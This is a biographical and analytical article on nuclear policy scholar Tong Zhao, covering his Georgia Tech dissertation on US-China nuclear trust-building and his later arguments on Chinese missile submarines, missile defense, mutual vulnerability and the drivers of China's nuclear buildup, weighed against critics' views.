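# Tong Zhao: From a Georgia Tech Doctorate to Senior Fellow in Nuclear Policy at Carnegie

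## Education and early posts: from physics to a doctorate on nuclear trust

Tong Zhao is a Chinese nuclear policy analyst and a senior fellow with the Nuclear Policy Program and Carnegie China at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a research institute based in Washington. He writes about nuclear weapons, arms control and missile defense, mostly as they affect relations between China and the United States.

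Nuclear deterrence means preventing an attack by threatening nuclear retaliation. The threat is credible only if a state could still retaliate after suffering a nuclear attack, an ability known as second-strike capability. A state with thousands of warheads can generally count on enough of them surviving. A state with a small arsenal has to protect its missiles, for instance by moving them around on trucks or sending them to sea in submarines. China had a small arsenal when Zhao, still a doctoral student, published *How to Engage China* (2011) in The Diplomat. He listed four things that could undermine its deterrent: a nuclear first strike, a first strike with conventional weapons, missile defense (systems that detect and intercept incoming missiles) and advanced surveillance from space. These threats are more dangerous in combination, because missile defenses that could not stop a full salvo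 might stop the few missiles left after a first strike.

Strategic stability is a condition in which no nuclear state has a strong incentive to strike first or to race for more weapons. Governments disagree on its exact meaning. Gallagher (2019) found in *China on Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Strategic Stability* that Americans usually assess it in technical and military terms, looking at who has which forces, how good the warning and communications are, and what inspectors could detect. Chinese assessments give more weight to the state of the political relationship. Chinese scholars are also divided, according to Brookings' *Chinese perspectives on strategic stability engagement with the United States*. Some treat nuclear weapons as one factor among many in relations between states, while others define stability more narrowly as low incentives to attack or to race.

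Arms control, in the broad sense that Gallagher uses, is cooperation between states to make war less likely, less destructive and less expensive to prepare for, and to reduce the role of threats and force in their relations. It includes treaties that cap warheads and no-first-use policies, which are pledges never to use nuclear weapons first in a conflict. American and Chinese experts discuss these subjects regularly, but the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2016) described the exchanges as often difficult and inefficient, in part because even a word like "deterrence" has different connotations for the two sides. In his doctoral work, Zhao examined whether three decades of such discussions had produced any trust.

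### From Tsinghua to Georgia Tech

Zhao earned a bachelor's degree in physics and a master's in international relations at Tsinghua University in Beijing, both before 2008. He also worked for the Office of Foreign Affairs of the Beijing municipal government and held a nonresident WSD-Handa fellowship at Pacific Forum, a policy institute in Honolulu that organizes unofficial security talks in Asia. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace's biographical page, *Tong Zhao*, gives no years for either post, but its hiring announcement of 1 September 2014, *Tong Zhao Joins Carnegie–Tsinghua Center for Global Policy*, lists both among his past positions. The Beijing job probably came before he left China to study, though neither Carnegie text confirms this.

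In 2008 he arrived at the Sam Nunn School of International Affairs at the Georgia Institute of Technology in Atlanta, where he earned a doctorate. Georgia Tech's *Nunn School Alum Writes Times Opinion Piece on Chinese Nuclear Arsenal* lists it as a PhD in "International Affairs, Science, and Technology", and Carnegie's page lists the same degree as "science, technology, and international affairs".

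The program suited a physicist who wanted to work on policy. By the end of 2010 Zhao had been a Sam Nunn Security Fellow and had taken part in the Nuclear Scholars Initiative, a six-month course at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington. Participants meet senior specialists on nuclear weapons, write a research paper and defend it before a panel. Zhao and Shaheen Dewji, a nuclear engineering student who followed him a year later, were the first from Georgia Tech to be admitted, according to the university's *Shaheen Dewji accepted into Nuclear Scholars Initiative program* (2010). Both worked closely with Adam Stulberg, a professor of international affairs, and Nolan Hertel, a nuclear engineer. Stulberg became Zhao's main adviser, and Hertel sat on his dissertation committee.

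Zhao had made only two brief trips abroad before 2008 and knew the United States from textbooks, he recalled in *Nunn School Distinguish Alumni Award Recipient Passion for Physics and International Security*, a 2021 Georgia Tech profile. He called the move "very eye-opening and life-changing." He found Americans more amicable than he was used to, and said that relations between people in China could be "very indifferent." He could also attend conferences and policy workshops that he would not otherwise have reached, and they drew him further into arms control research.

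Zhao also said that he disagrees with many colleagues at home, who believe that the United States wants a comprehensive missile defense network in order to neutralize China's nuclear deterrent. He said he had followed the arguments inside the American policy community closely and was convinced that this could not be the aim. He was looking back after thirteen years, in a profile that the school published to honor him, so his recollections probably lean warm. The missile defense example is more informative than the rest because it includes a specific belief and his reason for holding it.

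### The Stanton fellowship at Harvard

Georgia Tech announced in August 2013 that Zhao would go to Harvard as a Stanton Nuclear Security Fellow (*Nunn School PhD Candidate Selected for Prestigious Harvard Fellowship*, 2013). He would hold the pre-doctoral fellowship for a planned eleven months while finishing his dissertation. At the Harvard Kennedy School's Belfer Center for Science and International Affairs, he divided his time between two research groups, the Project on Managing the Atom and the International Security Program. The center's 2011–2012 Stanton fellowships had also involved a year in residence under both programs.

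The money came from the Stanton Foundation, whose founder, Frank Stanton, was a former president of the broadcaster CBS. In 1954 President Eisenhower put him on a committee to draw up the first comprehensive plan for American survival after a nuclear attack, and Stanton took charge of the part on communications. He later chaired the RAND Corporation, the defense research institute. The foundation supports fellows to develop a new generation of thinkers in nuclear security, and it wants research that policymakers can use.

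Zhao used the year to work on trust between the American and Chinese nuclear communities. He had outlined the problem in a 2011 article for The Diplomat, after watching unofficial talks between the two countries. He argued that Americans build trust from the bottom up, starting with cooperation on small, specific matters and expecting success to lead to larger ones. Chinese officials work from the top down. In their view, the two governments can cooperate on particular policies only after they accept each other as friends and partners.

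Nuclear talks can easily stall even when nothing about nuclear policy has changed, if Beijing reads an arms sale to Taiwan or a dispute in the South China Sea as a sign that Washington is not committed to the relationship. Zhao suggested that Washington renounce the use of its planned prompt global strike weapons, designed to hit distant targets quickly, against Chinese nuclear forces. He also suggested that Beijing encourage research and debate at home about its nuclear policy, which he thought was more transparent than the government realized.

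At Harvard he set out to test the two approaches against each other. He described his plan in a memo for the Stanton Foundation's *Stanton Nuclear Security Fellows Seminar*, where he complained that people in this field constantly invoked "trust" without defining it. He limited the study to trust between the two countries' nuclear and strategic communities, leaving out general political trust, because those communities have stable membership and clear boundaries and a researcher can follow them over time.

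His early findings showed problems with both approaches. Trust-building from the top failed because leaders did not adequately reciprocate the other side's first move, and because the usual way of conducting arms control discouraged risk. Trust-building from below created groups of experts who shared a language and got on well, and Zhao saw some evidence that it promoted empathy. It was less successful at spreading trust beyond those experts, but he still thought it had better long-term prospects. The Belfer Center's public seminar *Trustbuilding in the U.S.-China Nuclear Relationship* offered a preliminary analysis of the same questions. The announcement does not name the speaker, but the subject clearly matches his research.

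### The dissertation

Georgia Tech posted the notice of his defense, *IAST Doctoral Dissertation Defense* (2014), on 5 August 2014, and the university's repository dates the finished work to 22 August. By then he had moved from comparing the two approaches to a narrower question. In *Trust-building in the U.S.-Chinese nuclear relationship*, Zhao (2014) asked whether operational-level engagement increases China's trust in the United States in nuclear matters, and if so, how. Operational-level engagement is his term for working contacts between two countries on arms control and nonproliferation, below the level of top leaders. His question does not cover American trust in China.

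Zhao distinguished two kinds of trust. Strategic trust rests on recognized common interests. Beijing might, for example, rely on Washington to oppose the spread of nuclear weapons because it sees that Washington, too, would lose if they spread. Moralistic trust rests on shared moral principles, so each side expects the other to behave decently because they agree on what decent behavior is. Strategic trust should last about as long as the common interests do, but moralistic trust could sustain a relationship when interests diverge.

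In Zhao's view, researchers had not explained whether or how trust arises between states that initially see neither common interests nor shared principles. China and the United States started close to that position. Mao Zedong regarded Atoms for Peace, Eisenhower's program for sharing civilian nuclear technology, as hypocritical propaganda, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026). China joined the International Atomic Energy Agency only in 1984 and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty in 1992.

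Contacts between specialists also grew over the same years. Chinese nuclear scientists began to attend meetings in the United States in the 1980s, as Wheeler (2014) recounted in *Track 1.5/2 Security Dialogues with China*, a study for the Institute for Defense Analyses, which advises the Pentagon. China first invited scientists from the American weapons laboratories to its nuclear weapons facilities in 1991, and the two countries' weapons laboratories held formal exchanges from 1994 to 1998.

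The argument rests on three cases. Zhao did not name them in the abstract of the dissertation, but in the memo for the Stanton Foundation he had planned on these:

- the negotiations between the two countries over the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty, which forbids all nuclear test explosions;
- their dealings over North Korea's nuclear program;
- their efforts to keep the nuclear relationship between themselves stable.

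He chose these issues because they were the most important areas of the relationship and because their outcomes differed, from successful cooperation through mixed results to failure. He analyzed the content of American and Chinese thinking on each issue, looking for changes that working-level contact had caused. He also traced decisions step by step to study top leaders' role.

Zhao concluded that contact works through two mechanisms. One is the growth of an epistemic community, political scientists' term for a network of experts who share knowledge, methods and a vocabulary across borders. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2011) published an account of how this happened among Chinese weapons scientists. At first they joined only technical discussions, on matters such as the consequences of nuclear war or the verification of reductions, where they and their foreign counterparts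 could both use graphs and formulas. They then formed friendships, developed trust, and became confident enough to talk about policy. A joint Chinese-American glossary of nuclear terms, which the US National Academy of Sciences and its Chinese counterparts began in 2006, came from the same kind of contact.

The other mechanism is communication from experts to their leaders. Experts who have spent years meeting with Americans can explain what the other side wants and fears, and the leaders revise their view of where interests overlap. In China, organizations handle much of this communication. Wheeler named the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association and the China Foundation for International Strategic Studies as the most important go-betweens for Chinese officials and Western experts. Zhao argued that the expert community helped leaders of the two governments see their common interests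 in more similar ways.

But he also found that the same contact encouraged China's nuclear community to think in terms of realpolitik, judging other states by their power and interests rather than by principle. This weakened moralistic trust, so whether engagement builds trust depends on the kind of trust.

Zhao did not explain in his abstract how contact has this effect, but Gallagher's account of Chinese attitudes suggests a possible explanation. China has historically valued declarations of intent and self-restraint, above all no first use, more than counting weapons, while American negotiators want numbers and inspections. A Chinese specialist who learns to argue in American terms becomes better at finding a bargain that suits both sides, but may also come to think that pledges of good intentions, including China's own, are not worth much.

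### How far three cases can carry the argument

Three closely studied cases can show that a mechanism exists, but not how often it operates or how large its effect is. If a proposal first appears in a technical workshop, then in a Chinese expert's advice to the government, and then in a changed negotiating position, the workshop probably contributed to the change. Zhao sensibly chose cases with different outcomes, but contact took place in all three, so none shows what Chinese leaders would have concluded without it. The cases are also not independent, since they involve the same two countries in overlapping years and, very likely, many of the same people.

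The convergence has other possible explanations. Events can change a country's interests, and North Korea's first nuclear test in 2006 gave Beijing reasons for concern that did not depend on seminars. Gallagher offers a more direct challenge. She argues that progress came when Chinese leaders believed that the United States and other nuclear powers were moving toward China's own ideas, not because Chinese officials and experts "learned" to think about arms control as Americans do. If she is right, the experts mattered much less than Zhao's first mechanism implies.

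Her account also gives a simpler explanation for the loss of moralistic trust, which is that those hopes "have repeatedly been disappointed." A Chinese strategist who had watched American policy on missile defense and long-range precision weapons could have turned to realpolitik without ever meeting an American. Comparing Chinese specialists who had a lot of contact with Americans to those who had little would help tell the two explanations apart. If both groups turned to realpolitik equally, contact was not the cause.

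The direction of influence is also uncertain. Wheeler reported that Chinese participants told Americans they hold coordination sessions before unofficial meetings. If so, a change in what Chinese experts say may reflect instructions from their superiors, and a researcher analyzing their words could wrongly conclude that the experts were influencing those superiors. Language is also unreliable evidence because an expert can adopt American vocabulary simply to be understood.

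Wheeler published a cautious assessment a month after Zhao's dissertation. He found that unofficial talks added modestly and slowly to American understanding of China's nuclear intentions, and that they might foster "perhaps even a degree of trust" among repeat participants. China was reluctant to send its best-informed and best-connected strategists, which would weaken any channel to the leadership, and American participants complained that even modest ideas rarely led to government action. The comparison with Zhao is imperfect because Wheeler asked what Americans learn from unofficial talks, whereas Zhao asked about Chinese trust and included official working negotiations such as those on the test ban. Still, Wheeler's findings look closer to Zhao's fellowship memo, in which trust mostly stayed among the experts, than to the finished dissertation.

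In the memo for the Stanton Foundation, contact from below promoted empathy but had trouble spreading trust outside the expert community. In the dissertation, it shifted perceptions at the top and damaged moralistic trust. Further work on the cases may well explain the change, and the new distinction between kinds of trust would have sorted the same evidence differently. But a conclusion that changed this much in roughly a year probably depends a good deal on how one reads the cases.

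The growth of an expert community is the best supported part of the argument, since Zhao, Wheeler and the Carnegie account of the weapons scientists all describe it. The claim about top leaders is weaker, and the claim that contact itself eroded moralistic trust is the hardest to separate from rival explanations. Zhao attributed his own view of American missile defense to close observation of the American debate, which suggests how contact can shape one specialist's views. In 2021 he said that many of his Chinese colleagues did not share his view.

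## Nuclear policy research in Beijing from 2014

On 1 September 2014, ten days after the date on Zhao's finished dissertation, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace announced that he was joining the Carnegie–Tsinghua Center for Global Policy in Beijing as an associate. He would study arms control, missile defense, strategic stability and Chinese foreign policy.

The Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, set up the center at Tsinghua University under an agreement with the university's School of Humanities and Social Sciences, and drew on its experience running a center in Moscow since 1994 (Carnegie Endowment, 2010). The first director, Paul Haenle, had worked on China for the National Security Council staff at the White House, and the Tsinghua scholar Yan Xuetong led the management board. American and Chinese specialists were to work there on common problems, including nonproliferation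 and arms control. The Carnegie Endowment (2015) also wanted the center to introduce Chinese ideas to the rest of the world. According to Founders Pledge's *Carnegie-Tsinghua Center for Global Policy*, the center hosted semi-official and unofficial dialogues, so Zhao, who had recently written a dissertation on whether working contacts build trust, now worked for an organizer of such dialogues.

Carnegie's website shows Zhao's current title even beside his old publications, so only biographies from the time show when he was promoted. ThinkIN China's *ZHAO Tong*, an undated biography from his first years at Carnegie, lists him as an associate. He was a fellow by September 2018, according to ChinaFile's *China and the U.S. Nuclear Posture Review* (2018), and the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace used the same title when he presented a report that October. Georgia Tech called him a senior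 fellow in May 2021, when its international affairs school gave him its Distinguished Alumni Award. His second promotion therefore came between October 2018 and May 2021.

He also held a virtual visiting fellowship at the Cooperative Monitoring Center of Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear weapons laboratory. NSI's *Tong Zhao Biography* lists it among his past posts but gives no dates.

### Missile submarines

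Zhao's *Tides of Change* (2018) examined a belief common among Chinese experts, that submarines carrying nuclear missiles make nuclear war less likely. A submarine at sea is hard to find and should survive an attack that destroys missiles on land. Admiral Liu Huaqing, often called the father of the modern Chinese navy, estimated that less than a tenth of China's land-based missiles would survive a large nuclear first strike. In 2011 other Chinese naval experts estimated that 5 to 10 percent of weapons on land and on aircraft would survive, and up to 90 percent of those at sea. If retaliation is certain, an enemy gains nothing by striking first, and China has less reason to fire early or build more warheads.

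Zhao agreed that China's purpose was defensive and that submarines have this effect if they can stay hidden, but he doubted that China's could. American naval intelligence judged in 2009 that the Type 094, the class China was deploying, was noisier than a Soviet design from the 1970s. Its JL-2 missile had a range of about 7,200 kilometers, too short to reach the continental United States from Chinese coastal waters.

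China therefore had two ways to use the submarines. It could keep them in a bastion, a stretch of nearby sea guarded by its ships and aircraft, where they would be fairly safe but could not hit the American mainland. Or it could send them into the Pacific, past island channels that the United States, Japan and Taiwan watch closely. Many analysts expected China to choose a bastion in the South China Sea and, in a serious crisis, to try to break out. But an adversary that detected missile submarines putting to sea during a crisis might think an attack was coming and try to sink them first. China was developing a longer-range missile, the JL-3, that would ease the problem, but Zhao did not expect it soon.

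Guarding a bastion has its own risks. China would need many more ships and aircraft in waters that several neighbors claim, and those neighbors could see the buildup as an attempt to dominate the region. American forces hunting an ordinary Chinese attack submarine might appear to be hunting the nuclear force. If Beijing feared losing its missiles to conventional weapons, it might also reconsider its no-first-use pledge.

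Zhao also worried about who could order a launch. China had traditionally stored warheads apart from its land-based missiles in peacetime, but a submarine on patrol is of little use without warheads aboard. Communication with a submerged vessel is unreliable, so leaders who expect an enemy to cut the link may be tempted to authorize the crew in advance to decide on a launch. British captains carry a sealed letter from the prime minister to open if the country has been destroyed, while an American crew needs a code that arrives only with the president's order. An arrangement like Britain's better protects the ability to retaliate, but it raises the risk of an unauthorized launch.

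The increase in launchers was also likely to alarm Washington. China had about 52 land-based launchers that could reach the continental United States. Each Type 094 carries twelve missiles, so a fleet of five to eight would add 60 to 96 launchers and more than double the total. Zhao was not convinced that military need fully explained the submarine program. He thought China's leaders were largely following the major powers when they decided to develop nuclear submarines in 1958, six years before the country's first nuclear test. He saw nationalism and the interests of the armed services as possible influences in more recent years.

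He recommended that China keep the fleet small, avoid continuous patrols and explain what the submarines are for. He wanted Washington to declare that it would not hunt them.

The best published argument against such a declaration comes from Matthew Costlow, an American defense analyst, who wrote about nuclear policy in general and did not discuss submarines. His chapter appears in *US-China Mutual Vulnerability* (Santoro 2022), a Pacific Forum collection of American, allied and Chinese views. Costlow pointed out that Democrats and Republicans have long wanted the ability to limit damage if deterrence fails, including by destroying enemy weapons before their launch. He added that nobody can verify a promise to remain vulnerable, and that both sides would have strong reasons to break it once a war began.

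A promise not to hunt submarines has the same weakness, because the American sonars and attack submarines would remain. Zhao thought that distrust and the secrecy of submarine operations ruled out a formal, verifiable agreement. The promise could still change how navies behave in peacetime, but it would be least believable in a war, when China would most need to rely on it.

### Missile defense and a small arsenal

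Fear of a first strike also explains much of China's objection to missile defense. In a hypothetical case, a state has 100 warheads, and an enemy's first strike leaves it with 20. It fires all 20 in retaliation, but interceptors stop 15 and only 5 arrive. If the state had fired before the attack, the same interceptors would have faced 100 warheads, and 85 would have arrived.

If the state doubles its arsenal to 200 warheads and nothing else changes, 40 survive and 25 arrive, five times as many as before. A government that worries about interceptors therefore has a strong reason to build more warheads, even if it does not want to attack anyone.

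In practice neither side can be sure of its figures. Costlow noted that the United States had kept no more than 44 interceptors to defend its homeland. If it fired three at each incoming warhead, it could engage only 14. The number of surviving Chinese warheads depends on American weapons and, increasingly, on those of American allies. Zhao (2020), in *Conventional Long-Range Strike Weapons of U.S. Allies and China’s Concerns*, singled out conventional hypersonic missiles, which could open gaps in China's defenses for larger attacks with older weapons.

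In June of the same year, Zhao (2020) asked in *Narrowing the U.S.-China Gap on Missile Defense* why the U.S. and Chinese governments viewed the same interceptors so differently. He described a security dilemma, in which one state's defensive measures make another feel less safe, so both arm further. He believed that each government sincerely saw its own actions as defensive, and that each had left enough unsaid for the other to assume the worst.

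Many Chinese analysts assume that Washington has an unannounced plan to stop every missile China could fire in retaliation, a goal they call "absolute security". Zhao did not share this belief, but he thought his colleagues had some grounds for suspicion. Washington had said that its homeland defenses were meant for North Korea and Iran, but had not explained how China could distinguish them from defenses against Chinese missiles. Nor could Beijing tell whether the United States was holding back by choice or because a larger system was too expensive and difficult.

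Americans, in turn, often suspect that China's complaints are a pretext. Chinese officials rarely say whether they are worried about their long-range nuclear missiles, their regional missiles or the strengthening of American alliances. Some of the responses Chinese experts propose, such as cyberattacks and strikes on radars and satellites, would be useful in many kinds of war and can look to American planners like preparations for one.

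In 2016 the United States decided to deploy THAAD, a defense system against shorter-range missiles, in South Korea. Chinese technical experts believed that its powerful radar could track China's long-range missiles and help interceptors in the United States find the warheads. American officials dismissed the claim as unsound and insincere. Zhao wrote in his chapter of Santoro's volume that this made the Chinese more suspicious. He wanted experts from both countries to study such disagreements together, using public data. He also wanted China to work out how much retaliation it considers sufficient, and the United States to look for clearer technical distinctions between regional and homeland defenses. A mutual understanding on no first use would directly address the fear of a first strike.

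Costlow objects that Washington had already tried reassurance. American officials had said since 2001 that homeland defense was not aimed at China, and several times offered to answer technical questions about the THAAD radar, but Chinese officials declined. The number of interceptors stayed low over the same period, and the United States had cut its nuclear arsenal by more than 80 percent since the end of the Cold War. If China expanded its arsenal anyway, better explanations would probably not have stopped it.

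This is a serious problem for the part of Zhao's program that depends on talking. It weakens his account of the misunderstanding less, since he argued that general assurances fail when they leave the technical questions unanswered. In *Managing the Impact of Missile Defense on U.S.-China Strategic Stability*, Zhao noted that many American military experts and some officials also recognize that missile defense gives China a reason to modernize its nuclear forces.

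The later Golden Dome program tests his disagreement with his Chinese colleagues. In 2019, the Pentagon still stated in its missile defense review that the United States relied on deterrence, rather than interceptors, against Russia's and China's long-range missiles. In January 2025, President Trump signed an executive order, *The Iron Dome for America*, for the program he soon renamed Golden Dome. The order called for defending the country against missile attacks from major powers as well as smaller states, and for interceptors in space.

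Zhao had said in 2021 that a comprehensive defense against China's deterrent could not be the American aim. That was a reasonable description of official policy at the time, but it was wrong about what Washington would want four years later, and the colleagues he disagreed with were more accurate. The order does not prove that earlier administrations had been hiding such a plan, but it suggests that Zhao gave too much weight to the debate he was watching, in which supporters of a broader defense had not yet won. His 2020 report holds up better than his remark to Georgia Tech because in it he took seriously the possibility that American restraint came from cost and technology and might not last.

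A system meant to stop Chinese missiles may also be unable to do so. Brad Roberts, an American nuclear strategist who contributed to Santoro's volume, argued in 2022 that even a perfect defense against ballistic missiles would leave China other ways to deliver nuclear weapons. But a Chinese planner has to prepare for what the system might become. In the invented example, a few more interceptors would be enough to stop the last 5 warheads.

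### Mutual vulnerability and the 2021 essay

In August 2020, *Managing the Sino-American Dispute Over Missile Defense* (Zhao, 2020) described an unusually public argument in China about the size of its nuclear arsenal. Hu Xijin, chief editor of the nationalist newspaper Global Times, had called for 1,000 warheads. By autumn 2021, commercial satellite images indicated that China was building more than 100 new missile silos, and the Pentagon expected the arsenal to reach at least 1,000 warheads by 2030.

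Zhao explained the expansion that November in a New York Times essay, *Why Is China Building Up Its Nuclear Arsenal?* He attributed it to Chinese leaders' belief that the United States was growing desperate to stop their country's rise, and argued that slow improvements in missile defense could not account for so abrupt a change. In his view, the leaders saw American pressure over human rights, Hong Kong and Taiwan as attempts to destabilize China, and feared that a weak nuclear force would encourage more pressure. They meant the buildup to make Washington give up this perceived assault and accept mutual vulnerability, in which neither state can start a nuclear war without risking its own destruction.

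He argued that Washington should acknowledge that this relationship already exists. Few American experts doubt that China could retaliate against the United States, so the statement would concede nothing new, but it would signal to Beijing that Washington was not trying to escape retaliation and was willing to coexist. Zhao pointed to a precedent, the 1985 statement by Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought." He hoped that a similar commitment would slow the arms race and allow talks on new missiles and anti-satellite weapons.

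Zhao wanted a dialogue before China received formal acceptance. Beijing would use it to explain what it expected and to offer something in return, such as renouncing force in territorial disputes. China would also have to stop treating ordinary criticism of its human rights record as an attempt to overthrow its government. He admitted that the plan could backfire if Beijing concluded that building missiles had worked and that building more would win further concessions.

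Costlow's first objection to recognizing mutual vulnerability was that the term is unclear. It could mean that one Chinese warhead could reach the United States or that a hundred could, and that they could do so even after an American first strike or only before one. Washington would want to set the number low and Beijing would want it high. Because China has the smaller arsenal, it could cite the agreement against American weapons, while the United States could hardly do the same. Costlow also thought that the lack of recognition could not by itself explain the sudden growth of China's arsenal, because the United States had never acknowledged mutual vulnerability since China's first nuclear test in 1964, yet the arsenal grew slowly for decades.

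American allies have a different worry. Japan relies on the United States to threaten nuclear retaliation on its behalf (extended deterrence). In Santoro's volume, the Japanese analyst Masashi Murano applied the "stability-instability paradox," the idea that when two states cannot risk nuclear war with each other, one of them may feel safer starting a smaller conflict. China's coast guard was already more than twice the size of Japan's and was chasing Japanese fishing boats in and around Japanese waters. Beijing might go further if it believed Washington would not escalate. Murano added that limiting missile defense to satisfy China would also leave the United States more exposed to North Korea and make American promises to Japan and South Korea less believable.

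Another Japanese scholar, Sugio Takahashi, has noted that the Soviet Union built up its forces for a decade after the United States accepted mutual vulnerability with it in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. It also invaded Afghanistan and deployed new missiles against Europe, and America's European allies demanded more nuclear protection. The Australian analyst Rod Lyon thought that Australia could support recognition if China accepted some restraints on its arsenal, but would have trouble with a gesture that rewarded China for rapidly adding warheads.

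Zhao had acknowledged the allies' concern in his essay. He replied that China should first offer reassurances about its conventional forces and Taiwan, but these would be concessions on matters that Beijing regards as closed. He accepted that point in his chapter for Santoro, where he wrote that Chinese leaders leave no room for compromise over territory. He added that some Chinese experts see the nuclear buildup as a way to keep the United States out of a war over Taiwan. If those experts are right, China wants recognition partly for the same reason that Japan opposes it.

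Roberts agreed with Zhao that the United States should accept mutual vulnerability, but he doubted the essay's claim that this would help defuse the arms race, writing, "I wish that it were so, but I am skeptical." In his view, clear assurances might have mattered around 2001, when the United States was leaving the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, but twenty years later Chinese leaders had settled views of American intentions and had already spent heavily on their response. Roberts favored acceptance because it would clarify for American planners and allies what they were competing for. He wanted it to emerge from long, high-level talks, in parallel with talks with Japan, because one president's statement might not outlast that presidency.

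The main weakness of the essay is that Zhao's remedy does not match his diagnosis. If fear of American political hostility drives the buildup, a statement about nuclear weapons does not address most of the cause. He conceded in the 2022 chapter that acknowledgment alone was unlikely to change Chinese thinking. Zhao (2024) later examined the political explanation at full length in *Political Drivers of China’s Changing Nuclear Policy*. He still thought that acknowledgment could ease one fear, that the United States would threaten to use nuclear weapons first in a conventional war.

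On 3 January 2022, less than two months after the essay appeared, the leaders of China, the United States, Russia, Britain and France jointly repeated the Reagan–Gorbachev sentence, but China's arsenal kept growing. This was a weak test, because the five governments were repeating a general principle and Washington did not acknowledge mutual vulnerability with China. Still, Zhao had offered that sentence as his model, and the arsenal's continued growth favors Roberts's doubts about how much such words could still achieve.

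## Senior fellow in Washington: his present role and arguments

Zhao was still at the Beijing center in October 2021, a few weeks before his New York Times essay, according to the page for *Inside China's Nuclear Strategy*, a Chicago Council on Global Affairs podcast interview. A biography from February 2022 also places him in Beijing. A later, undated biography from the Asia-Pacific Leadership Network describes him as a visiting research scholar at Princeton University, "usually based in Beijing." It mentions his 2018 and 2020 reports but not his next one, from July 2024, so it was probably written before then.

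On the web page of Zhao's 2024 report, Carnegie describes him as "formerly based in Beijing" and places him in Washington. This is weaker evidence of when he moved than it seems, because Carnegie now prints the same sentence beside a commentary that Zhao (2022) published in May 2022. He moved to the United States after February 2022 and probably by the summer of 2024, but neither Carnegie nor the network gives a date.

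Zhao's present post is in both Carnegie's Nuclear Policy Program and Carnegie China. The Nuclear Policy Program tries to reduce the risk of nuclear catastrophe by studying particular dangers and promoting practical measures against them. Carnegie China is a research center on contemporary China, based in East Asia. It also publishes on nuclear energy, and in October Zhao (2026) wrote about civilian reactors in *Can China Turn Its Small Modular Reactor Ambitions into Commercial Reality?* China expected to start the Linglong One, a 125-megawatt reactor on the island of Hainan, by the end of the year. It would be the first commercial small modular pressurized water reactor on land. He thought that making such projects commercially successful would be harder than the engineering.

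The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace also lists him as a nonresident researcher at Princeton's Science and Global Security Program. He is an associate editor of the journal *Science & Global Security* and belongs to the International Panel on Fissile Materials, a group of experts on the plutonium and enriched uranium used in nuclear weapons. A May 2026 author note in *China Books Review* confirms the nonresident role, so his visiting post at Princeton appears to be over.

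His position at the Asia-Pacific Leadership Network, a group of former leaders, officials and scholars who work against the spread of nuclear weapons, is less clear. The undated biography lists him on the network's board of directors. The network still lists him as a member, but with the old description of his Princeton post, and Carnegie's biography does not mention the network.

### Technical and political causes of the buildup

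Most American experts, and many Chinese ones, attribute China's buildup to new American weapons. In *Political Drivers of China's Changing Nuclear Policy*, Zhao contrasted this technical explanation with a political one. The technical explanation assumes that planners in Beijing estimate how many warheads would survive an attack and get past interceptors, and build more when the estimate falls. The political explanation starts from what leaders think nuclear weapons do for their country's standing and its dealings with rivals.

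He accepted that the technical pressures were real. American nuclear weapons had become more accurate, the United States had tested an interceptor against a target resembling a long-range missile, and in 2019 it had left a treaty banning intermediate-range land-based missiles. But these improvements had been gradual and fairly public. China had not expanded its arsenal much after Ronald Reagan proposed a nationwide missile shield, the Strategic Defense Initiative, in 1983, or after the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002. Then it built three large missile silo fields at the same time, although it had usually introduced new weapons step by step.

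Zhao also found the choice of silos odd. They may help against a first strike by giving an attacker many more targets to destroy, but they are an expensive answer to missile defense. China could have invested in missiles that maneuver, in better decoys, or in launches from directions that American radars cover poorly. Russia also worries about missile defense and developed unusual delivery systems instead, although Zhao noted that an arms treaty and an already large arsenal probably influenced its choice. His argument counts against missile defense as the main cause, but it doesn't rule out another technical cause, fear of a first strike, which silos are suited to address.

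As further evidence, Zhao cites senior Chinese specialists, including military ones, who had argued shortly before foreign researchers discovered the silos that the country's deterrent was still largely credible. Many of them told him privately that they still did not understand the military reason for the buildup. State media dismissed the silos as windmills, and officials later denied any significant expansion. Zhao reasoned that if American weapons were the cause, Beijing could have said so and put pressure on Washington.

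This is suggestive, but a government that kept its specialists out of the decision could have had a military reason that it never told them. The denials are not strong evidence either, since Beijing is secretive about its nuclear forces in general.

The sudden pace of the buildup is his best evidence, but China's growing wealth could explain some of it. In his review essay *The Bomb is Back*, Zhao (2026) argued that Mao kept the arsenal small because China could not hope to match the superpowers. Mao compared trying to do so to "a beggar competing with a king over treasures." A richer China can afford weapons that its generals wanted decades ago, perhaps for technical or political reasons.

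Zhao cited statements by Chinese leaders to support the political explanation. Mao complained in 1964 that imperialist countries looked down on China because it had only grenades. Deng Xiaoping said in 1988 that without the bomb China would not have its international status. In 2016, Xi Jinping called nuclear weapons a "strategic pillar" of great-power status.

Zhao thought Xi wanted more than prestige. A 2020 textbook from China's National Defense University says that strategic deterrence can, under certain conditions, achieve political goals directly. In Zhao's view, Xi's goal was to make the United States accept a peaceful relationship with China and respect its political system. Zhao called this "political stability" and distinguished it from "nuclear stability," his name for strategic stability in the narrow military sense. Chinese leaders use "strategic stability" to describe the relationship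 as a whole.

### Who decides in Beijing

According to Zhao, Xi first decided to expand the nuclear force because he expected tension with Washington to grow. As relations got worse, he came to see an existential threat and sped up the program. Xi also lifted limits that earlier leaders had placed on the military's nuclear plans. With his endorsement, the People's Liberation Army could make operational decisions with little outside scrutiny. Policymaking became more secretive, and traditional nuclear experts lost influence.

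In Zhao's view, this makes policy less coherent. The leader believes that a stronger arsenal will improve China's position, and the military builds weapons based on that belief, including some for controlling escalation in a war over Taiwan. If Zhao is right, few people in the system can ask how many warheads are enough.

In his review essay, Zhao gave the example of Fu Cong, then head of arms control at the foreign ministry, who told an international conference in 2019 that launch on warning would be incompatible with China's no-first-use policy. Launch on warning means firing after sensors detect an attack but before the enemy's warheads land. The military was already pursuing that capability, and Zhao concluded that Fu apparently did not know. Zhao added that senior diplomats he had spoken to were often unaware of military documents that contemplate nuclear threats to deter conventional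 attacks on strategic targets. Although diplomats may feign ignorance, Fu had little to gain from a statement that his own military would contradict.

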